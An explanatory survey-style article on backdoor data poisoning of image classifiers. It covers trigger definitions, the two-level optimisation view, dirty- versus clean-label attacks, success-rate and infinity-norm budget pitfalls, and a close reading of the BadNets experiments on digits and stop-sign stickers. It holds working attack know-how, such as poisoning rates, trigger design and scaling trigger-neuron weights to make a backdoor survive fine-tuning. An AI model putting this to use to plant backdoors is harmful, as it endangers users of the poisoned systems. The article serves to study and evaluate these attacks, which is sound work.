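# Backdoor data poisoning of image classifiers: triggers, the infinity-norm budget, and the move from changed labels to clean labels

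## What a backdoor poisoning attack is

In a backdoor poisoning attack, an attacker alters or adds a small share of a machine-learning model's training examples. The model then works normally on ordinary inputs, so its owner notices nothing. But when an input contains the trigger, a mark the attacker chose in advance, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The usual example is a road-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs but labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) identifies BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

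### Images, classifiers and training

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset commonly used to test these attacks, contains 60,000 photographs of that size, divided equally into ten classes that include trucks, deer, dogs and cats.

An image classifier is a function f that takes such a list and returns a class label. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. The network computes a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

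To train an image classifier, the model's owner collects pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y its label, and chooses a loss function that scores each prediction. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights in many small steps to lower the average loss over the training set. If a pattern appears with a label often enough, weights that respond to the pattern lower the loss, whether the pattern is a good reason for the label, such as a deer's antlers, or a bad one, such as a sticker.

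After training, the owner tests the model on images that were not used in training. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), if the score is satisfactory, the user assumes that the model will do as well on other data and deploys it. A backdoored model passes this test because an ordinary test set contains no triggers.

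### The definition

Let the training set be D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}. The attacker has a trigger operator T, a function that takes an image and returns the same image with the trigger in it. For a patch, T overwrites a few pixels in one spot. For a full-image trigger, it adds a faint pattern to every pixel. The attacker also picks a target label t and a set I of indices, the training examples to poison, and for each i in I puts an altered pair in the place of (xᵢ, yᵢ). (Some attackers add new pairs and leave the old ones alone.) The victim trains f on the result. The attacker wants two things of the trained model:

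f(x) = y, for clean images x with true label y

f(T(x)) = t, for triggered images whose true label is not t

No real model satisfies either condition on every image, so in practice each is a matter of degree.

This notation largely follows a recent survey, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, but leaves the form of the poisoned pairs open. Abbasi and colleagues write every poisoned image as T(xᵢ), a training image with the trigger already in it. NIST likewise assumes that the attacker adds the pattern to both the poisoned samples and the test samples. That assumption fits the attacks of 2017 but is too narrow for some later ones. In a hidden-trigger attack, the training images never contain the trigger used at test time. FLIP, an attack by Jha and colleagues, changes only labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining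 Over Ranking*, reproduced FLIP on CIFAR-10 with a faint wave pattern as the trigger. After 1,500 label changes (3% of the training set), a network trained from scratch assigned the attacker's label to 99.7% of triggered images of one class. With a small corner patch, their run reached only 32.4%, against a published 99.9%, so the attack is less robust than the 99.7% result suggests, but it is plainly a backdoor. It is therefore safer to define a backdoor attack by how the trained model behaves. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) does this: the model behaves normally without the trigger and gives the attacker's output with it.

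Defining a backdoor by behaviour alone is a little too broad, because a model that nobody has poisoned may also have some pattern that pushes images towards one class. NIST cites a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A poisoning backdoor must be caused by the poisoned training data, so the effect should be gone if the same network is trained on the clean data and shown the same triggered images.

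### Two levels: the attacker's problem and the victim's

An attacker who only supplies data cannot set the weights. The attacker chooses the data, the victim's training algorithm turns the data into weights, and only then does it become clear whether the choice was a good one. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write this as a problem with two levels, one inside the other. Let δ stand for the changes to the training images and Δ for the set of changes that the attacker allows. In slightly simplified notation:

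minimise over δ in Δ:  L(V; θ′) + L(W; θ′)

where θ′ is the θ that minimises:  L(D(δ); θ)

The lower line describes the victim's training. D(δ) is the training set with the poison in it, and θ′ are the weights the victim gets by training on it in the ordinary way.

The upper line states the attacker's problem, which is to find the δ whose resulting weights make two losses small at once. V is a set of clean images with their true labels, so a low loss on V means that the model still classifies clean images well. W is a set of triggered images, each with the target label t, so a low loss on W means that the trigger makes the model predict t. The two losses express the two conditions of the definition in a form that an optimiser can use. The set Δ contains every δ that meets the attacker's limits, such as a cap on the change to any single pixel value (the norm budget).

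The training change δ and the trigger are separate in this formula. An attacker can use the trigger itself as δ, as BadNets does, or choose a δ that looks quite different but still leads the trained model to respond to the trigger.

Solving the problem exactly takes a great deal of computation. To evaluate one candidate δ, the attacker would have to run the victim's entire training. To improve it by following gradients, the attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel change through every training step. According to Cinà and colleagues, the early methods that tried to solve two-level poisoning problems directly were too demanding for deep networks. Attackers therefore take shortcuts. The one that needs the least computation is to fix the trigger beforehand, stamp it on some images and skip the upper line, though the survey notes that this can make the attack weaker and easier to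 detect. Other attackers replace the upper line with an easier goal that they hope will have the same effect. Since attackers seldom know the victim's network, they often do the calculation on a surrogate model that they have trained themselves, and rely on the poison also working on the victim's model.

### Three attacks that are easy to confuse with it

Small edits to the two-level problem turn it into other well-known attacks.

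If the attacker keeps only the clean set V and tries to maximize the loss on it, this is an availability attack. Accuracy falls everywhere and the model becomes useless. NIST observes that owners can usually detect this by monitoring standard performance metrics, a check that backdoors are designed to pass.

Suppose instead that the attacker keeps both losses but fills W with unaltered images, each paired with the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. This is triggerless poisoning, which NIST calls targeted poisoning. The model misclassifies one particular photograph, and the attacker does not alter that photograph at test time. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) treat the lack of any change at test time as the main difference from a backdoor. They also note that triggerless attacks in the literature aim at a single image, while backdoor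 attacks aim at any image with the trigger, though they do not regard this difference as essential. It matters a great deal in practice. Feature collision, a well-known triggerless method, succeeded in 92% of their baseline trials but in only 7% when they mirrored the target photograph left to right. A trigger is supposed to work even on photographs that the attacker has never seen.

An attacker who does not tamper with training can still search for an adversarial example, which is a small change to a test image that makes a cleanly trained model with fixed weights err. NIST classifies this as evasion. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. Adversarial examples require control of only the test data, while triggerless poisoning requires control of only the training data.

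Backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations are distinct by definition, but they can be hard to tell apart in experiments. Most adversarial perturbations work on only one image, but a universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes a clean model misclassify most of the images to which it is added. Such patterns also carry over from one network architecture to another, and their effect looks much like that of a trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a related difficulty in models that already had a backdoor. A standard search for adversarial perturbations towards the backdoor's label succeeded at high rates in many configurations, but it was not possible to tell from the success rates alone whether a perturbation worked through the backdoor or through an unrelated weakness of the network. Anyone who claims that a faint pattern is a trigger therefore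 has to show what the same pattern does to a clean model.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker controls only some of the training data. People scrape training sets from the web, buy them or gather them from users, so anyone who can get images into the collection has this access. At the other extreme, the attacker runs the whole training process, for example as a cloud service the victim uses, and can alter the loss function or train the trigger and weights together. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which re-implements attacks and defences on common code, sorts 20 attacks by the access they need. Twelve need only the data, seven need control of the training, and one appears under both headings. An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model or flip bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. These methods may produce the backdoor behaviour defined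 above, but it makes little sense to call them poisoning if the attacker supplies no training data. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, data-only access is by far the most common setting in work on image classifiers.

An attack's success also depends on how the victim uses the data. Some victims train from scratch, starting from random weights. Others download a trained model and fine-tune it, often only its last layer. If the earlier layers stay frozen and the attacker has a copy of them, the attacker can compute in advance how the victim's model will represent each poisoned image. The attacker can't be sure of these representations when the victim trains from scratch, because the model learns them during training, from data that already includes the poison. An attack's success against fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it would work against training from scratch.

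A trigger may work on images of every class or only on images of one source class. In the second case, the model might classify a marked truck as a deer but still classify a marked horse correctly. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls these two cases source-agnostic and source-specific. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that most attacks and countermeasures up to then dealt with triggers that work regardless of class.

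The last thing an attacker may control is the labels, and later attacks moved from changing them to leaving them correct. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned image carries a label that does not match its content. For example, a picture of a truck with a patch added might be labelled "deer". Nothing in the picture looks like a deer, so training can lower the loss on that example only by making the weights respond to the patch or by memorising the image. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned image keeps its correct label. The attacker might add a patch to a picture of a deer and leave the label as "deer". A person who checks the labels finds no mistake, but the model can predict the label from the deer itself, so training does little to make the weights respond to the patch.

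NIST considers clean labels the more realistic assumption and says that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned images. Its example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus engines assign the labels. Most attacks assume that the attacker can also change labels, and only four of the 20 in BackdoorBench leave them correct.

### Measuring an attack

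The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the training set. In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 500 poisoned images give a rate of 1%. If a clean-label attacker draws all 500 from the target class, they are also 10% of that class's 5,000 images. Papers use both figures. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the rate at 50% for clean-label attacks and 5% for the others. On CIFAR-10 the 50% has to be a share of the target class, since that class makes up only a tenth of the data. Both rates therefore come to 2,500 images.

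A poisoning rate, given as a percentage of the whole training set, is meaningful only together with the number of images. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% while they varied the size of the training set, and with it the number of poisoned images. The success of the attacks changed a good deal, with no consistent trend, and two of the attacks swapped places in the ranking.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. It is most useful when compared with the clean accuracy of a model trained on clean data. In their reproduction of FLIP, Dey and Islam measured 92.57% with clean labels and 89.47% after the 1,500 label changes, a drop of about three percentage points. With ten classes of equal size, a three-point drop overall could be three points in every class or thirty in one, so the average doesn't show which classes were affected.

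The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label. The 2020 review and Abbasi and colleagues instead define it over the whole test set, while *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) and Xu and colleagues leave the target class out. Suppose the target label is "deer" and someone adds the trigger to all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, of which 1,000 are deer. With the target class left out, the rate is computed over the other 9,000 images.

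| Model | Other images labelled "deer" (of 9,000) | Deer labelled "deer" (of 1,000) | Success rate | Rate with deer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor works | 6,300 | 980 | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| Backdoor fails | 180 | 950 | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Clean model | 90 | 950 | 1.0% | 10.4% |

The wrong formula adds less than three percentage points to the success rate of the attack that works, but it raises the rate of the attack that fails from 2% to 11.3%. Nearly all of that 11.3% comes from deer images that the model correctly classified as deer. The error is therefore worst in evaluations of weak attacks and of defences, where the rates should be close to zero.

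The bottom row of the table is the control required by the definition, and many evaluations omit it. Even a clean model assigns some triggered images to the target label by mistake, and the number depends on the classes. Dey and Islam measured this error rate on the 1,000 test images of a single source class. A model trained on clean labels classified 0.1% of the triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore show a weak effect for trucks and deer, but none for dogs and cats.

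The floor can be much higher when the attacker has optimised the trigger against a model, because the pattern may then act partly as a universal adversarial perturbation. If the clean model in the table had labelled 3,600 of the 9,000 images "deer" instead of 90, the attack would still score 70%, but anyone with the pattern could get 40 of those points without access to the training data.

Published success rates also don't all measure the same thing. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, each trial consists of poisoning a training set, training a model and testing it on one target image. The success rate is the share of trials that worked, usually out of 100. With 100 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. A rate measured on 9,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point, but it describes only one trained model, and retraining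 on the same poisoned data may give a different rate.

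## What the infinity-norm budget limits

Success rates are also hard to compare when one attacker changes the training images more than another. Many papers therefore cap how much any pixel value may change. This cap is the budget ε, usually 8/255 or 16/255. Pixel values are rescaled from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, so a budget of 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 of the original 255 steps, or about 6% of the range.

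### The norm and how attackers stay within it

Let z be the list of changes to an image, with one entry for each red, green or blue value. The infinity norm of z is the size of its largest entry:

‖z‖∞ = max |zᵢ|

Researchers also use the ℓ0 norm, which counts the entries that changed, and Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If four values change by +3, 0, −12 and +5 steps, the infinity norm is 12, the ℓ0 norm is 3 and the Euclidean length is about 13.3. Raising the +5 to +12 would leave the infinity norm at 12. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on adversarial examples, describes the infinity norm as a budget that lets any number of pixels change, each by up to the full amount. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) gives a reason for preferring the infinity norm. Euclidean length adds up over all the values, so the same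 change per pixel produces a larger number in a larger image, while the infinity norm stays the same.

The infinity norm is also easy to enforce. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) builds a trigger by alternating gradient steps, which make it more effective, with projections, which bring it back into the budget by clipping each entry to the range from −ε to +ε. With a budget of 16/255, a proposed change of +23 steps becomes +16, and a change of −5 stays as it is. Attackers must also clip the resulting pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 255, so a pixel at 250 can rise by only 5. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this second clip in its trigger operator. The clip can only make a change smaller, so the triggered image stays within the budget.

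Some attacks use a penalty instead of a cap. Feature collision, the triggerless method, originally added a penalty to its loss that grew with the squared Euclidean distance from the base image. This discourages large changes but does not rule them out. To impose a hard limit, Schwarzschild and colleagues dropped the penalty and projected the image back into the budget after each step.

### Which change the budget applies to

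Papers that state the same ε may apply it to different things. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on cleaning poisoned training images, applies it to the trigger itself, which it defines as a pattern, "often a patch", whose infinity norm is at most 8/255 or 16/255. *PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and explains the bound as a way to keep the attack imperceptible. The bound suits a faint full-image trigger such as that of Narcissus, which is the only attack with a trigger, patch or otherwise, that either paper lists among its tests.

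Schwarzschild and colleagues apply the budget to the whole poisoned image, including any patch. In their benchmark, no pixel value may differ from the base image by more than 8/255. A black-and-white patch at full contrast can change a value by more than 200 steps on the 0–255 scale, so in a training image it must be faded until it changes no value by more than 8. The limit does not cover the patch that the attacker adds at test time.

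A joint limit on the total change to an image is stricter than the design of the attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). That attack first perturbs an image to make it harder to classify and then adds a patch. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation but did not count the patch. They also made a fainter patch, which shifts the existing pixel values by 16, 32 or 64 steps instead of overwriting them. Even then, separate limits are looser than a joint one, because a perturbation of 16 steps followed by a patch of 16 steps can move a value by 32. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, therefore had to lower the opacity of this attack's changes to compare it with their own at 16/255.

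In Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger attack, Souri and colleagues apply the infinity-norm budget only to changes to the training images, not to the patch. The patch is small, colourful and plainly visible when the attacker adds it to a test image. They argue that an attacker may find it easier to alter a deployed model's inputs than to get a visible patch into the training data unnoticed. Zeng and colleagues similarly argue that people review test images less closely than training images, because test images often arrive online and need an immediate prediction.

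Zeng and colleagues list the largest change that each attack in their comparison makes in training and at test time:

| Attack | In training | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 255/255 | 255/255 |
| Blend (a pattern mixed into the whole image) | 51/255 | 51/255 |
| Label-consistent attack | 16/255 | 255/255 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor attack | 16/255 | 255/255 |
| Sleeper Agent | 16/255 | 255/255 |
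| Narcissus | 16/255 | 48/255 |

Four of these attacks have the same training budget, but at test time three of them use a full-contrast patch, while Narcissus only triples the strength of its faint pattern. Trigger strength at test time can greatly affect the success rate. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images (0.04% of the training set) with a trigger of strength 4/255. With the same training data, the trigger succeeded on 37.5% of test images at that strength and on 95.9% at 10/255.

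The infinity-norm budget for BadNets is 255/255, which allows any change to a pixel value. The trigger is small because it covers a small area. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) uses the ℓ0 norm to constrain patch triggers and the infinity norm to constrain optimised poisons. Its 4 by 4 patch covers 48 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

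The phrase "a small patch bound by an infinity-norm budget" therefore accurately describes only some of these attacks. It fits the label-consistent attack in the benchmark, where the patch is faded to meet the budget in the training images only. BadNets sets no such budget for its small patch, Narcissus has a budget but doesn't use a small patch, and Sleeper Agent has both but doesn't apply the budget to the patch.

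### Why the budget favours spread-out patterns

If a pattern changes k values by exactly ε each, its Euclidean length is ε√k. A 3 by 3 patch changes 9 pixels, or 27 values, while a pattern covering a whole 32 by 32 image changes all 3,072 values.

| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | Values touched | Infinity norm | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 patch at 16/255 | 27 | 0.063 | 0.33 |
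| Full-image pattern at 16/255 | 3,072 | 0.063 | 3.48 |
| 3 by 3 patch at full contrast | 27 | up to 1 | up to 5.20 |

At the same budget, the full-image pattern has nearly 11 times the Euclidean length of the patch. To match it, the patch would have to change each of its values by about 171 steps, more than ten times the budget. A full-contrast patch can exceed the full-image pattern's length, which helps explain why BadNets works with so few pixels.

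The extra length is useful because a network adds up contributions from many pixels. For example, a single unit might multiply each pixel value by a weight wᵢ and add the results. Under an infinity-norm budget of ε, an attacker can change this unit's output by at most ε times the sum of |wᵢ| over the values the trigger touches. The attacker reaches this maximum by raising each value with a positive weight by ε and lowering each value with a negative weight by ε. A full-image pattern can use all of the weights instead of the 27 available to a patch.

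The gap widens with image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger photographs, an image has 150,528 values. A full-image pattern at 16/255 then has a length of about 24.3, while the length of a 3 by 3 patch is still 0.33. The same infinity-norm budget therefore gives the attacker more room at higher resolutions. Zeng and colleagues suggest this partly explains why their attack did so well on a set of 224 by 224 face photographs, where three poisoned images (0.024% of the training set) were enough.

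How well a trigger works depends on its direction as well as its length. Brightening every pixel by 16/255 gives the same length as alternately raising and lowering neighbouring pixels by 16/255, but brightness is a poor signal because photographs already differ in overall brightness. Yang and colleagues note more generally that, under the same norm bound, a change can be less distinctive in a direction where natural images vary a lot than in one where they vary little.

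### Is a change within the budget invisible?

An infinity-norm budget is usually meant to keep people from noticing the change. Research on adversarial examples often assumed that it would. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, which include the infinity norm. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight rotation as a counterexample, since people can barely notice it but it can produce a large norm. Pixel norms also treat all pixels alike, although people pay more attention to some, such as those on edges.

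Schwarzschild and colleagues found that attacks described as clean-label often produced easily visible distortions. Feature collision, which had no hard cap on the size of its changes, made an image of a cat unrecognisable. Convex polytope, another triggerless attack, made an image of an aeroplane extremely noisy with a budget of 25.5/255. When they lowered the budget to 8/255, the success rate of convex polytope fell only from 88% to 80%, but that of the label-consistent attack fell from 86% to 10%, so some of the published success had depended on larger changes.

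It is less clear whether 16/255 is small enough to be imperceptible. Souri and colleagues note that earlier backdoor papers assumed it was, but cite a 2020 study in which people inspecting the images detected the poisoned ones effectively. They therefore repeated their attack with smaller budgets. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set), the attack succeeded on 85% of triggered images at 16/255 and on 37% at 8/255, the other usual budget.

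Whether a poisoned image passes inspection also depends on what the inspector is looking for. Turner and colleagues chose a limit at which every image they inspected still matched its label, but they did not check whether anyone could see the perturbation. A noisy picture of a bird labeled "bird" can pass this test, and that may be enough if the victim checks only for wrong labels.

Researchers have looked for similarity measures that better match human vision. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS runs both images through a trained network and measures the distance between the network's internal responses, so a lower score means more similar images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS correlated with human viewers' judgements more strongly than Euclidean distance did, reaching 0.94 for the best network. But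 *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes too faint for people to notice can often reverse the results of such measures.

Recent backdoor papers report LPIPS scores, but a low score is weak evidence that a trigger is invisible. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* treats faint patterns with scores below 0.29 as imperceptible, at budgets of up to 32/255. In the same paper, the original BadNets triggers scored below 0.11, even though Turner and colleagues describe the standard BadNets patch as clearly visible. LPIPS averages over positions in the image, so a small patch has little effect on the score however conspicuous it is.

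A trigger can also exceed the usual budget and still change the image only slightly by other measures. *Lilith* (2026) reports triggers whose largest change averaged 0.106, or about 27/255, with an LPIPS perceptual distance of only 0.034, and describes them as visually subtle. Their mean squared change was 0.0033, slightly less than the 0.0039 produced by changing every pixel value by 16/255.

*IU* (2026) limits its triggers by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the mean squared change in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. The paper describes an earlier attack's triggers, at about 19 decibels, as visibly intrusive; its own range from 26 to 34. A pattern that changes every pixel value by the full 16/255 has a PSNR of about 24 decibels, below that range, and one at 8/255 has about 30. At 32 and 34 decibels, the triggers were harder to see but less successful. At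 26 and 28 decibels, they had a higher PSNR than the earlier attack's triggers but did not score better on SSIM or LPIPS, two other measures of image similarity.

Whether people notice a trigger depends on the picture as well as the trigger, so no single number for the trigger can predict it. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) blended the same Hello Kitty image into different photographs. The image was easy to see on plain backgrounds, especially white ones, and much harder to see on complex ones. An attacker who chooses the base images can therefore make the poison less visible without lowering ε.

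A norm also measures the distance from a base image that the inspector may never see. A poisoned image can be far from its base and still look like an ordinary photograph. Yang and colleagues exempted BAAT, one of the attacks they tested, from the pixel budget because it uses a generative model to edit attributes of what the picture shows, and an infinity-norm bound does not naturally describe such edits. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, alter the internal representation from which an image generator produces a picture. Their formal definition requires the trigger to be invisible to people but sets no limit on the change to any pixel.

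## BadNets: a visible patch and a changed label

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) copied some of the training images, put a bright mark or a sticker on each copy, changed the copy's label and trained a network on the enlarged set. The attack had no pixel budget, and its triggers were easy to see. It is a dirty-label attack whose poisoned images contain the same trigger that the attacker uses at test time.

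### The trainer as attacker

The attacker in BadNets is whoever trains the model. In 2017, training a large network could take weeks on many graphics processors, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a model someone else had trained.

A user who outsources training sends the trainer a dataset and a description of the network, including the number and size of its layers. The trainer sends back the weights. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they measure the network's accuracy on validation images the trainer has never seen, and accept the network only if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. As long as the network passes this check, the trainer can add images, change labels, adjust the training algorithm's settings or even write the weights by hand.

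The trainer can't change the network's architecture, because the user would notice. Otherwise, the trainer could easily run two networks side by side, one to classify the image and one to detect the trigger, and add a final layer that outputs the attacker's label whenever the second network detects it. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a single network, built exactly as the user specified, could do both with the right weights.

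BadNets found the backdoored weights by poisoning the training data. It added stamped, relabelled copies of a random share of the training images, kept the originals and trained the network on everything. In some runs, the training error settled only after BadNets also changed the step size and the batch size (the number of images used for each update), which an attacker who supplies only data can't do.

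### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network with four layers of weights, trained on clean data, classified 99.5% of them correctly. Gu and colleagues tested two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so an ordinary digit could not set off the backdoor. This also made the triggers very easy to learn, since only poisoned images had bright pixels there.

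The simplest attack aims to make the network label marked images of one digit as one other digit. There are 90 such pairs, and Gu and colleagues trained a network for each with the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. The journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a range of 0.45% to 0.67%, against 0.5% for the honest network.

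An error on a marked image means that the network did not give the attacker's label. The highest error rate for any pair of true and target digits was 0.09%, when the attacker wanted ones to be read as fives. MNIST's standard test set contains 1,135 ones, so that rate corresponds to one image.

A second version, the all-to-all attack, labelled every marked digit as the next digit, so that a marked 3 became a 4. This is harder to learn because the network has to recognise the digit as well as the mark to give the label the attacker wants. The backdoored network's error was still only 0.56% on marked images and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with 0.50% on clean images for a network trained only on clean data.

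Gu and colleagues also varied the share of stamped copies in the training set. With more copies, the error on marked images fell and the error on clean images rose. The attack still worked at 10%, the smallest share they plotted. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 10% is between 6,000 and 7,000 stamped copies, depending on whether the total includes them. That is large by later standards, but they were not trying to find the smallest number that would work.

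### Stickers on stop signs

After deliberately simple experiments on digits, Gu and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 8,612 photographs of US roads taken from cars. Their network finds the traffic signs in each photograph and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. The dataset includes each sign's position but not its angle, so they could place the trigger on the sign and scale it to the sign's size, but they did not tilt it to match.

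They relabelled marked stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained one network for each sticker:

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three stickers caused the backdoored networks to classify more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues describe the networks' average accuracy on clean images as comparable to that of a cleanly trained network, which is fair for the yellow square and the flower. The bomb sticker lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points overall and by 12 points on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class. A user who compared the accuracy of each class with that of a cleanly trained network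 might well have noticed this drop, although most users outsource training because they have no such network.

The table doesn't show how often the honest network classifies a marked stop sign as a speed limit, which is the control that the definition of a backdoor requires. A second experiment with the yellow square partly fills this gap. The attacker gave marked signs of all three classes a random wrong label, to cause errors of any kind. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly. The honest network classified 82.0% of marked signs correctly, eight points less than for clean ones, so the sticker causes some errors by itself. The honest network was correct on 81.3% of marked stop signs, so it can't have classified more than 18.7% of them as speed limits. At least 71 points of the yellow square's 90.3% must therefore come from the poisoned training.

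Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger added only digitally to the training images can work as a physical object, though a single photograph is little evidence of how reliable the attack would be at other distances, at other angles or in poor light. Other researchers had already designed stickers that made normally trained networks misread stop signs, but they had to search for patterns that worked. An attacker who controls the training can pick almost any sticker, including one that wouldn't look odd on a road sign.

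### Inside the networks

The networks in these experiments are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, and a filter gives a strong output wherever the input resembles its pattern. Filters in the first layer act directly on pixels, so researchers can display them as small images and see what they respond to.

In the digit networks trained for the all-to-all attack, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared only to recognise the trigger, whether it was the single pixel or the pattern. The attacker was not allowed to add a separate trigger detector to the network, but training had in effect produced one, using part of the capacity that the user had specified.

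BadNets found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. It suggests this is partly because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so no single small filter matches them all. Early layers of a convolutional network usually respond to edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into more complex shapes, and the network may build its sticker detector the same way.

The detector did show up in the last convolutional layer. Gu and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity in that layer over clean images and over marked images, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons stood out. They describe these neurons as active if and only if the trigger is present, and all others as unaffected. Averages can't quite establish that, because a neuron that responded strongly to a few clean images would still have a low average.

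### Retraining for Swedish signs

A user might expect transfer learning (fine-tuning a model for a new task) to remove a backdoor, since the new training data is clean and the labels are different.

To test this, Gu and colleagues acted as a user who downloads the backdoored US network to classify Swedish traffic signs. The Swedish dataset has five categories and the US one has three, so they replaced the final layer with a larger one. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with the clean US network.

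BadNets also tries to strengthen the backdoor before the user downloads the model. It multiplies the weights leading into the three groups of neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of up to 100.

| Swedish network derived from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on marked signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% |
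| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without strengthening, the sticker lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and by 2.5 points in the honest one, so the backdoor survived but was much weaker. The 25% drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract matches the network strengthened by a factor of 20, whose accuracy on marked signs was 25.1 points below the honest network's. Its accuracy on clean signs was also 4.4 points lower, which a user with a point of comparison could notice.

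The effect also varied considerably between sign categories. On mandatory signs, the sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 22.3 points and the honestly trained network's by only 4.8. On warning signs, the drops were 22.6 and 17.3 points respectively, so most of the backdoored network's drop would have happened without the backdoor.

After retraining, the backdoor still reduced accuracy on marked signs, but the attacker could no longer choose the label. Gu and colleagues counted any misclassification of a marked sign as a success. The attacker probably lost control of the label because retraining barely changed the connections from the trigger neurons to the new layers. These neurons are in the layers that the user keeps, so they still respond to the sticker, but they are mostly inactive during retraining on clean signs. The size of each update to a connection depends on how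 active the neuron is, so their connections stay close to their random starting values. When a sticker appears at test time, the neurons send a strong signal through these connections, which disrupts the classification without favoring a particular label.

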